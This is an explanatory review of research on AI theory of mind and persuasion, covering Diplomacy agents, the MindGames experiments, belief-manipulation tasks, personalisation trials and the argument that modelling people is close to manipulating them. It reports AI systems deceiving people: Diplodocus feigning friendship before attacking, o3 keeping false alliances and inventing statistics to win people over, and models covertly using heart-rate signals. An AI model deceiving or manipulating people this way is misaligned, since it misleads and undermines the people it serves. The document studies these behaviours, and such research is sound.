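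Another Meta system, Diplodocus, could mislead people even in a version of the game that forbids messages. In one game against Zijlstra, it moved into his territory and then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, although this served no tactical purpose. He took the orders as an offer of friendship, began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Dharna and colleagues note that its training had included substantial information about human play. That would have helped it send a signal that an experienced player would recognise, though the episode does not show that it planned the whole sequence.

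### Language models as Diplomacy players

Later systems need much less Diplomacy data. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to choose moves and beat Cicero with 1.5% as much training data. This is evidence of more efficient strategic learning, not of better negotiation. DipLLM still depended on planning, because it relied on moves generated by other models' searches.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had general-purpose language models play the full game, including negotiation, without fine-tuning. The larger models did best, but the smaller ones played adequately. A single network predicts the other players, chooses the moves and writes the messages, so researchers can no longer attribute a misleading message to a particular component, as they sometimes could with Cicero.

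Imitating Diplomacy players still affects how language models negotiate. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) studied eight tactics in human games, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of them tended to gain more supply centers that year, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. These correlations do not show that the tactics caused the gains, since a player in a strong position also has more to offer. Language models used a different mix of tactics from people, and fine-tuning on human games made their mix more like that of people.

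General-purpose models also differ in how readily they deceive. In 2025 the media company Every ran dozens of games between them and described the results in *would your llm ever lie to you*. OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners, while Anthropic's Claude models persistently preferred peace, even when it meant certain defeat. *would your llm ever lie to you* describes striking games rather than measuring how often each model betrayed its allies, and newer models have since replaced the ones that played. But the games suggest that whether a model betrays its allies depends on more than the incentive to do so, which is the same for every player in Diplomacy.

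## Persuading people with and without working out what they think

A language model that changes someone's mind may have worked out what that person knows and wants and chosen its words to fit, or it may have used arguments that work on most people. Unlike Cicero, a general-purpose language model has no separate component for predicting people, so researchers have built tasks that a persuader should rarely complete without understanding its listener.

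The ability these tasks look for is planning theory of mind: working out another agent's mental states and planning actions that change them to bring about a wanted result. The cognitive scientists Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman described it in 2022. Question-and-answer tests such as the Sally-Anne task do not require it, because the test-taker only predicts what a character will do. To test it in both people and models, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, introduced a game called MindGames. (*The MindGames Challenge*, a competition for AI agents, is a separate project with a similar name.)

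### One game of MindGames

A persuader and a target discuss three AI policy proposals, A, B and C. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose A. The target knows only five and initially prefers C.

Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. It scores each proposal by adding 1 for every increase it knows about and subtracting 1 for every decrease. Based on the five facts it knows, A and B score 0 and C scores 1. The persuader then tells it that A would speed up development and that C would reduce safety.

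| What the persuader has told the target | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed, C decreases safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B increases speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Either of the first two facts alone would produce a tie, and the target keeps its earlier choice when there is a tie. Telling the target everything also fails, because B really is the best proposal for it. Every game has this structure, so the persuader has to reveal two of the four missing facts and withhold the other two.

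The target in the original game is a simple program that picks the proposal with the highest score. It truthfully answers questions about what it knows or values but offers no information unprompted, and rhetoric has no effect on it. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see the target's knowledge and values and could win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about them. Targets differ in what they like, and one that disliked fast development would score proposal A lower for its effect on speed.

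A persuader can also win by luck. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two spoil the result and five make no difference. If the persuader picks n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that both necessary facts then turn up among the other seven. The result peaks at about 7.5% when n is six. The researchers used a stricter baseline of 10% for their tests against the program.

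### People ask questions, o1-preview discloses facts

In the 2025 study, 124 people recruited online played 202 hidden games and 199 revealed ones. They won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones, not a significant difference. The averages conceal a wide spread, since some people never won and others won every time. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, played about 200 games in each condition. It won 78% of the revealed games, but its success in the hidden games was not significantly above the 10% baseline. (The paper's various comparisons imply a rate between 10% and 20%.)

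The messages suggest why. In its first message of a game, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, while people disclosed 0.5. In about 40% of games, people asked about everything the target knew and valued, but none of the language models did so in more than 23%. People also won more often as a hidden game went on, from no wins after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

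Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal model of others that leads them to ask, and that the language models lack one. Their variations on the hidden game point to a narrower problem. o1-preview could gather the information and use it, but it rarely started to do so on its own, and a hint that it might ask about preferences was not enough. It won 60% of games when it was shown an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, which is about as often as when it could see the target's mental states. They ran only 20 games of each variation, but the improvements are large.

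The variations led models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, to ask more questions, in some cases in every game, but these models won no more often.

The researchers argue that knowing to ask is essential to theory of mind. This is reasonable, because someone who tries to persuade a stranger without wondering what the stranger wants is failing to consider the stranger's mind. But o1-preview may have failed to ask because it misunderstood the game, since it also asked more often when the instructions described the target as an automated system and avoided words like "believe".

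### From a program to real people

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, and then used people as targets instead of a program. In the second experiment, the researchers told the targets which likes and dislikes to adopt, and paid them a bonus if they chose the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. Targets did not know whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

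The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets. The human results against the program come from the 2025 study.

| Target | People, hidden | People, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% (202) | 22% (199) | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| People playing a role | 34% (44) | 35% (62) | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
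| People with their own values | 37% (57) | 54% (48) | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |

o3 did no better than o1-preview against the program. In one hidden game, it opened by praising A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't ask whether the target wanted those things until its fourth message, when it learned that the target disliked both. By then it could not take the facts back. It then claimed, without any support in the game, that A's effect on safety was several times larger than its other effects, and the program ignored this.

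When persuading people, o3 no longer trailed human persuaders. Its lead over them was statistically significant in the revealed condition of both experiments, but not in the hidden condition of either.

These comparisons use fewer than half of the games. The second experiment had 152 participants and 413 games. The researchers dropped 47 unfinished games and another 182 in which the target's first choice, before any conversation, did not fit the assigned values, leaving 184. The third experiment had 79 participants and 422 games. The researchers dropped 52 unfinished games and another 224 in which the first choice did not fit, leaving 146.

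The exclusions matter most for the 94%, which is 17 wins in 18 games. When the researchers put back the games with mismatched first choices, o3 still beat human persuaders in the revealed condition. In the third experiment, its improvement from hidden to revealed was no longer significant, but its lead over people in the hidden condition became significant. The evidence that o3 persuades people at least as well as other people do is therefore stronger than the evidence that it persuades better when it is shown their mental states.

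### Winning people over without asking

If o3 had learned to investigate its listeners between the first experiment and the second, its success with people would be no puzzle. But it asked them almost nothing. These are averages per hidden game:

| Target | Questions from people | Facts from people | Questions from o3 | Facts from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People playing a role | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
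| People with their own values | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions when they talked to people. Another analysis by Moore and colleagues shows that neither the human persuaders nor o3 chose facts as the original game required. The researchers took the facts disclosed in each conversation and calculated what the program would have chosen given those facts. In the hidden games of the second experiment, human persuaders would have persuaded the program 2% of the time, but they persuaded human targets 34% of the time. For o3, the figures were 2% and 51%.

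Human targets did at least as well as the program by their assigned values. They chose the same proposal as the program would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in another 20% and a better one in 19%. Some of the difference comes from ties, where the program keeps its first choice. This always hurts the persuader, while a person may see no harm in agreeing. Some games also contained a proposal that suited both players better than the target's first choice.

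People also volunteer what they think. A target who objects that a plan would hurt the oceans has revealed a value without being asked. According to Moore and colleagues, language models may be good at using this cooperation because they learned from text in which people cooperate. But the researchers argue that volunteered information cannot be the whole explanation, because a persuader who used it to choose the right facts would have persuaded the program too.

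They attribute the rest to rhetoric, to arguments that change what people value, and possibly to the amount of information o3 supplied. But when they controlled for message length and the number of distinct facts disclosed, longer messages were associated with less success in the second experiment, and the number of facts had no clear effect in either experiment. The style or content of o3's arguments must have mattered more than their quantity.

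In some of the published conversations, o3 also tried to persuade people by making up details. One role-playing target preferred a school lunch proposal that kept plenty of choice. When o3 said the extra options would waste 15% to 20% of the food, the target switched to the other proposal. It told someone else that 2% of an ocean energy project's revenue would restore kelp beds and coral. The game specified only whether each proposal raised, lowered or did not affect a few things, so o3 had invented these details. The conversations are selected examples and don't show how often o3 did this, or how often it was what persuaded the target.

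o3 did not ignore its listeners. The food waste it invented answered that target's stated reason for preferring the other plan. o3 is therefore better described as persuading people without first finding out their views than as persuading them without using their views at all. The experiments cannot separate the two more finely, because they compare the target's choice before and after the conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) points out that such measurements can show that persuasion took place, but not where in the conversation a belief changed or why.

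### Other explanations for o3's failure

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning theory of mind. This follows from the calculation with the program, for human persuaders as well as for o3. They also suggest that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, whereas o3 relies on learned associations between situations and strategies. The data don't fully support this suggestion, and the researchers list other reasons why o3 might have failed in the hidden games.

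One is error by GPT-4o, which judged whether the persuader's messages disclosed or asked for anything. A human rater checked 74 messages from all three experiments and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of 34 disclosures. But GPT-4o also judged the messages in the revealed games against the program, where o3 won 65% of the time, so its errors can hardly explain the large gap between the two conditions.

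The results fit better with the model planning poorly over several steps, or poorly tracking what it did and did not know. A revealed game can end after one good message, but in a hidden one the persuader must ask questions, remember the answers and only then disclose information. o1-preview succeeded after seeing an example, which suggests that it could follow such a plan but did not come up with it.

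The program's unnatural behaviour is the hardest explanation to rule out. In ordinary conversation, a persuader can do reasonably well by making an argument, seeing how the listener reacts and adjusting. That approach fails badly in a game where no fact can be withdrawn and the program simply repeats back the facts it has heard, even when they count against the persuader's proposal. People asked the program more questions than o3 did and gave away fewer facts, but their approach may have suited an unusual listener without reflecting a better understanding of minds.

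### Changing beliefs without conversation

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give people particular beliefs by controlling what they see. In one task, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria and the laptop in reception, with Olivia believing the laptop is in the break room. A model can achieve this by sending Olivia to the break room with the laptop, moving her to the cafeteria and then taking the laptop to reception while she is away. The task resembles the Sally-Anne story, except that the model has to create the false belief.

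The researchers created 120 goals, some of which combined up to three belief states or involved beliefs about beliefs. They set each goal in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks. Six models attempted all 600, and 40 people attempted 15 each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants.

For each goal, the researchers also wrote a story in which the beliefs came about and asked the models questions about it. The table covers the 440 tasks that included at least one false belief and leaves out two older models that almost never succeeded.

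| | Produced the beliefs | Answered every question about the story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of these models at answering questions about what people would believe, but the worst at getting people to believe it. Ackerman found a similar gap between stating beliefs and acting on them. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) also found one, using a set of short stories. Leading models answered more than 95% of questions about what a character knew correctly, but fewer than half of those about what the character would do. GPT-5 had no such gap. It achieved 74 goals without having answered the corresponding questions correctly, so its question-and-answer score is a poor guide to which beliefs it can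 produce.

The human score is not a general measure of human ability. Participants had first passed two easy versions of the task, but they had only one attempt at each of the main tasks. They also used a drag-and-drop display, while the models worked in text; the display was chosen because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text version. But people's results varied less across settings than GPT-5's did. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations in language and less on a single general ability.

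All the models, like the people, produced true beliefs more reliably than false ones. A model can give Olivia a true belief by making sure she sees something, but to give her a false one it also has to keep her from seeing what happens next. The researchers regard the difference as encouraging for safety, but it reflects this extra difficulty rather than any reluctance to deceive, and it was much smaller for GPT-5 than for weaker models.

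### Why both results can hold

GPT-5's success does not contradict o3's failure, because the models had to find out different things in the two tasks. Slater and colleagues told the models which beliefs to produce and how people form beliefs. The characters went wherever the model sent them, believed what they saw and had no preferences to discover. This is much closer to the revealed condition of MindGames, in which o1-preview and o3 also did better than people. Only the hidden condition required a persuader to notice that it lacked information about someone and to get it.

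GPT-5 is also newer than o3, and neither study gave the same model both tasks. GPT-5 might have asked the right questions in MindGames, so some of the difference between the studies' results may be due to a few months of progress.

### Tests of newer models

All of these models now have stronger successors. Three studies from October 2026 test the same distinctions on newer systems, but none uses MindGames.

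In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), GPT-5.4 played hide-and-seek against programs. In each round, both players choose one of two options, and the seeker wins if the choices match. Each program's belief is its estimate of how likely GPT-5.4 is to choose each option. When GPT-5.4 had to work out this belief from earlier rounds, it made the best choice in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers supplied the program's actual belief, it made the best choice in 96.3%.

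The high figure is not surprising, since a simple rule can turn the supplied belief into a good move. GPT-5.4's own estimates of the belief are more revealing. In a separate test with 24 matches, their average squared error was more than twice that of always answering 50%. That answer is hard to beat because the true beliefs were rarely far from 50%. Still, GPT-5.4 could not ask its opponent anything, so a failure to ask questions cannot explain the result. The older GPT-5, by contrast, formed accurate beliefs about its opponents in Sohail and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games. How well a model infers an opponent's beliefs evidently depends a good deal on the game.

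Results are more favourable in cooperative tasks. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models coordinate household chores and schedule meetings among people who knew different things. In 40 household tasks, the researchers compared performance with and without a correct list of everyone's beliefs.

| Model | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
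| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0% | 100.0% |

The list made a difference of at most two tasks, whereas in MindGames it made the difference between 6% and 65% for o3. But nobody in these households resists the model's plans, and the models can work out much of what people believe from a written history of events.

Even so, Yin and colleagues found the same separation between inferring beliefs and getting results. In another test on the household tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed nearly all the chores but identified only 71% of people's beliefs correctly. In scheduling, it identified every person's beliefs correctly but produced the best schedule given what one person knew in only 67.9% of the same cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro always found the best schedule, so this gap is not common to all recent models.

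*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to MindGames because it involves using conversation to persuade a target who has hidden reasons to resist. One simulated person might reject a proposal because it threatens their identity, and another because they dislike pressure. The persuader isn't told these reasons and sees only the conversation.

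The researchers trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to persuade these simulated people. After each of the target's replies, they privately asked the language model playing the target three questions, such as whether the persuader had understood its worries and whether it felt more open to the proposal. They scored its attitude from −1 to 1 by subtracting the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes" and averaging over the questions. They rewarded the persuader for increases in this score as well as for the final outcome.

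The trained model asked about the target's concerns in about 80% of its opening messages and later moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. It won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 scenarios, compared with 35.8% for a version without the reward for changes in attitude. Among models without this training, Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 25.8%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to ask questions before arguing, so at least some recent models begin by finding out about their listener, which o1-preview and o3 usually did not do. But it won full agreement only half as often as the trained model, so asking questions is not enough to persuade these targets. Liu and colleagues did not test a persuader that could see the hidden reasons, which would have shown how well the models used the answers they got. The trained persuader's success ranged from 45% to 75% depending on which model played the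 target. All the targets were language models, so it is still unknown whether the same strategy would work on people.

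## Whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

In the MindGames experiments, o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing. A more direct test of whether knowing the listener helps is to compare how persuasive the same model is with and without facts about that person. One of the best-known results in the field comes from a different comparison.

If personal information does make AI more persuasive, the added persuasion isn't necessarily manipulation. A financial adviser who knows that a client will retire next year can offer more relevant reasons than one who doesn't, and a client who acts on those reasons may be thinking clearly.

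### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either GPT-4 or another participant on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants argued randomly assigned sides, with four minutes to open, three to rebut and three to conclude. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

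The table shows how each opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal information about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without the facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

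The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it, so it does not isolate the effect of the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information gives 1.812/1.219, or an increase of 48.7% in the odds. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that a calculation error had produced that result. The corrected interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still mistakenly cited the 81.2% as confirmation that personalisation is a decisive factor.

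Percentage increases in odds also sound larger than the changes in chance they represent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An outcome with a 50% chance has odds of 1, and raising those odds by 81.2% brings the chance to 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. That is the article's other headline figure, the share of non-tied debates in which informed GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human. If the chance started at 5%, the same increase in odds would raise it to only 8.7%.

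Salvi and colleagues measured the 81.2% effect as an average change in agreement of 0.36 points on their five-point scale, or 9% of its range. Part of this effect arose because participants in the other three conditions tended to become more convinced of the side they had argued for, rather than because participants moved towards their opponent's side. Those who debated informed GPT-4 did not show this tendency.

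### A larger test on political issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. In each conversation, a model argued for a given position. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points.

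The researchers supplied personal information in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it in the model's prompt. The other two added nine facts, including age, education, ideology and party, and used them to train the model or to select its replies. Across the three methods, personal information added an average of 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point.

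| Change to the AI | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (open-weight Llama models) | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The reward model in the fourth row models listeners in general. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For the Llama models, this increased persuasion far more than facts about the particular person did. For commercial models, it added only 0.63 points, not much more than personal information did. Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive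 earlier conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

The amount of information in the conversation mattered most. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personal information added roughly as much as one and a half extra claims.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was prompted to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. It was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

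False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary prompt for facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also did not predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that makes many claims quickly may get more of them wrong.

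Someone who changes their mind because of a false statistic may have reasoned well from what they were told. The model misled them, and deceived them if the claim served to persuade them, but the accuracy scores don't measure whether it also bypassed their reasoning.

### Whether the two studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when both results are on the same scale. If points rise linearly with the logarithm of the odds, the corrected 48.7% corresponds to about 6 points out of 100, with an interval from just below 0 to about 12. That interval includes the larger study's 0.43 points. Salvi and colleagues had too few debates to distinguish a small effect from a large one.

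The effect of personal information may also really differ between the two studies. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so its choice of arguments mattered. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the six facts changed which issues it raised, since its style was much the same with and without them. The models in the larger study had room for many arguments, so it mattered less if a few didn't persuade the listener.

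The kind of information is a less likely explanation. The larger study supplied people's own reasons for their views, and in two of its methods demographic facts as well, but still found an effect of less than a point. One would expect someone's own reasons to be more useful than demographic facts, which are a poor guide to what an individual thinks about school uniforms.

### Written messages and newer conversations

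The evidence that personal information increases persuasion is stronger for one-way messages. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than generic ones, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) reviewed 53 experiments. According to a summary by the advertising research organisation ARF, personalised ads were also more persuasive on average, because people found them more relevant.

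Personalisation does not always make AI messages more persuasive. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which highly customised political messages did no better than a single basic argument. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi and Amieur, 2026) reports a test of AI-personalised ads on a real platform, where some strategies reduced engagement among some groups. People's survey ratings of the ads could also differ from how they behaved when they saw the ads.

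A model needs a profile less in a conversation, because it can respond to what the person says. Two trials in 2026 tested what a profile adds in conversations with GPT-5.4, and their results point in opposite directions.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK about a fictional flood barrier. Participants read experts' advice on how much money to set aside for its risks, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. For some participants, the assistant explained its arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. These analogies made a neutral assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. Adding praise and emojis recovered most of the lost persuasiveness, but the combination was no more persuasive than the neutral assistant without analogies.

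The analogies made the answers about 21 words longer without adding information about the budget, so they may have diluted the argument. They are also a shallow use of personal information. Comparing a risk budget to a spare watering can draws on a keen gardener's hobby without showing any knowledge of her doubts about the barrier.

Yazan and colleagues also explain how earlier work could overstate the benefit of personalisation. In three political experiments by Lin and colleagues, every chatbot used the participant's stated preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. When Lin and colleagues compared personalised and unpersonalised chatbots in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference.

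*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports the more favourable trial. In it, 240 American investors ranked three comparable pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. By chance, some had already chosen the AI's ranking. For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as age, job and income. In this group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the average move towards the AI's ranking was larger.

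Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, from 0 to 100. The AI's favourite gained 27.6 points relative to its least favourite when the AI used the profile, and 27.4 when it did not. The odds of a changed ranking were 2.76 times as high with the profile, but the average strength of preference hardly differed. A small shift can reverse the order of two nearly equal stocks, and with 120 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of a few points in the ratings. The result suggests that personal information matters most when someone is nearly undecided and has to choose.

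### Memory and hidden signals

Chatbots increasingly remember their users, and what they remember might give them more influence than questionnaire answers could. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a survey, and a third's received neither.

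People in all three groups grew closer to the chatbot to the same extent over the five days. After the first session, participants in both personalised groups were less inclined to take its advice than those in the third group. The chatbot with memory had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalise must have made people less receptive.

On the last day, participants decided whether to accept the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions but slightly more of the plausible ones. The researchers had not planned the comparison of plausible suggestions and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran, so the result is tentative and needs another study to confirm it. The trial measured willingness to take advice, but a chatbot that used its memory to argue for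 a fixed position might have more effect.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half the conversations, the model received these measurements, and the researchers told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

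Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations where it had the signals and 26% where it didn't. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, or about a tenth of its length. This is much larger than the effect of personal information in the political study, but it comes from two dozen people. The signals also may not have caused it, because the model got extra instructions only when it got the signals. With those instructions, it asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which could have changed the outcome even if it had misread everyone's mood. Giving the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate would test whether the signals themselves made the difference.

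### Influence without a better picture of the listener

Models can persuade very well without an advantage from personal information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI that had beaten them, the AI led by 4.1 points out of 100. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. The limit did not shorten the conversations or prevent the model from working out what its listener thought, so its lead probably came from the volume of its arguments.

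Covertly using someone's heart rate to persuade them is closer to manipulation than listing facts about housing policy, because the person cannot take that use into account. But Wei and colleagues measured changes in participants' opinions, not how participants reached them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) identifies this as a general gap in persuasion experiments, which do not track how often models use manipulative cues or whether those cues are associated with changes in belief.

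The stock trial offers slightly more evidence. Rahman and colleagues assigned the AI's ranking without regard to the participant, and the AI drew on the same evidence whether or not it had a profile. The personal details therefore helped persuade participants to accept a ranking that nobody had chosen to suit them. That is a reason to distrust such advice, but a participant could still have weighed a one-sided case carefully and found it convincing.

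All these trials measure how much extra information adds to a model's persuasiveness, not how much the model relies on its own representation of the listener. A chatbot without a profile can still infer a good deal from what someone writes, and in the stock trial even the comparison group told the AI their initial ranking and reasons. If the model had already inferred the useful information, a profile would add little, however much the model's persuasiveness depended on representing the person. To measure that dependence, researchers would have to suppress the model's internal representation of its user during a conversation and see whether it became less persuasive.

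## Whether modeling people leads to manipulating them

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell the AI which view to argue for. The results show how well it can influence people, but not whether it would try to without being told. Some AI safety researchers have worried that a small mistake in a system's design could lead it to use a good model of people against them, and have suggested building advanced AI without such models.

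### The proposal to avoid human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked AI safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without human models, alongside those that rely on them. They use the term broadly to include anything a system learns about people's wants from their statements, behaviour or approval, as well as attempts to imitate how people think. They expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop such models than one trained in an artificial virtual world.

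They argue that a bug or a confused design may make a finished system slightly different from the intended one, so designs close to the intended one should also be safe. A system with a good psychological model can predict which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. It could use these predictions to help people or to trick them, and the mechanisms would be much the same. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. Cicero's planner is a simple example, since it could use the same prediction to help an ally or to betray it.

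The argument also needs a plausible mistake that would turn one design into the other. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that developers might try to build a system that carries out a limited task and accidentally build one that pursues an objective without limit. In their toy example, the objective also has the wrong sign, so the system seeks what it should avoid. Such a system would do more harm if its objective concerned human preferences than if it concerned solving puzzles.

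Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that human models can make a system's work harder to evaluate, even without a bug. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transit system, and reviewers first test it on imaginary cities. Half its designs are good, and the reviewers approve all of those. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, 91% of the approved designs are good (0.5/0.55). But if the system has learned what reviewers like, they might approve 80% of its bad designs, and then only 56% of the approved designs are good (0.5/0.9). Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that a high score is weaker evidence of what the student knows. They acknowledge that avoiding human models would not remove the problem, because developers who keep revising a system until its designs pass also tend to select designs that fool them, but they expect this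 pressure to be weaker.

Their other concerns are more speculative. If a system cares about what people value, someone could control it by threatening those things. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer. Because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts with goals of their own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

They concede that human models would be hard to give up. Nobody knows how to specify most useful tasks without using information about what people want, and a system that could only prove theorems would not obviously make the future better. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. For some tasks, copying human thinking may also work best.

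### Three replies

One commenter on the essay thought the claim about closeness sounded like magical thinking. The commenter imagined a police data scientist who wants to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that the police can concentrate on those, and asked whether we should object because this system is too close to one that plans the perfect crime. The example is a good answer to the claim that any predictor of human behaviour is nearly a manipulator. Such a statistical formula takes no actions and contains little information about detectives. Maia-2 similarly predicts novices' blunders without trying to provoke them. But Kumar and Garrabrant were mainly concerned with far more capable systems that have general models of people and choose their own actions, and the example is much less reassuring about those.

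A second reply is that a system can't learn what people want without modeling them to some extent. A capable system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want at best halves the number that remain. Picking one behavior out of a million takes about 20 bits. A developer who withholds this information to prevent manipulation also makes it harder to get the system to do anything useful.

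*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that models should learn what each individual wants, but concedes that such systems would "gain powerful capabilities for manipulation". They would learn which arguments and emotional appeals work on a particular person, and might gradually change that person's preferences to suit someone else's commercial or political interests. Experiments on personalisation have so far mostly found small or uncertain gains in conversation, but few lasted long enough to detect gradual change.

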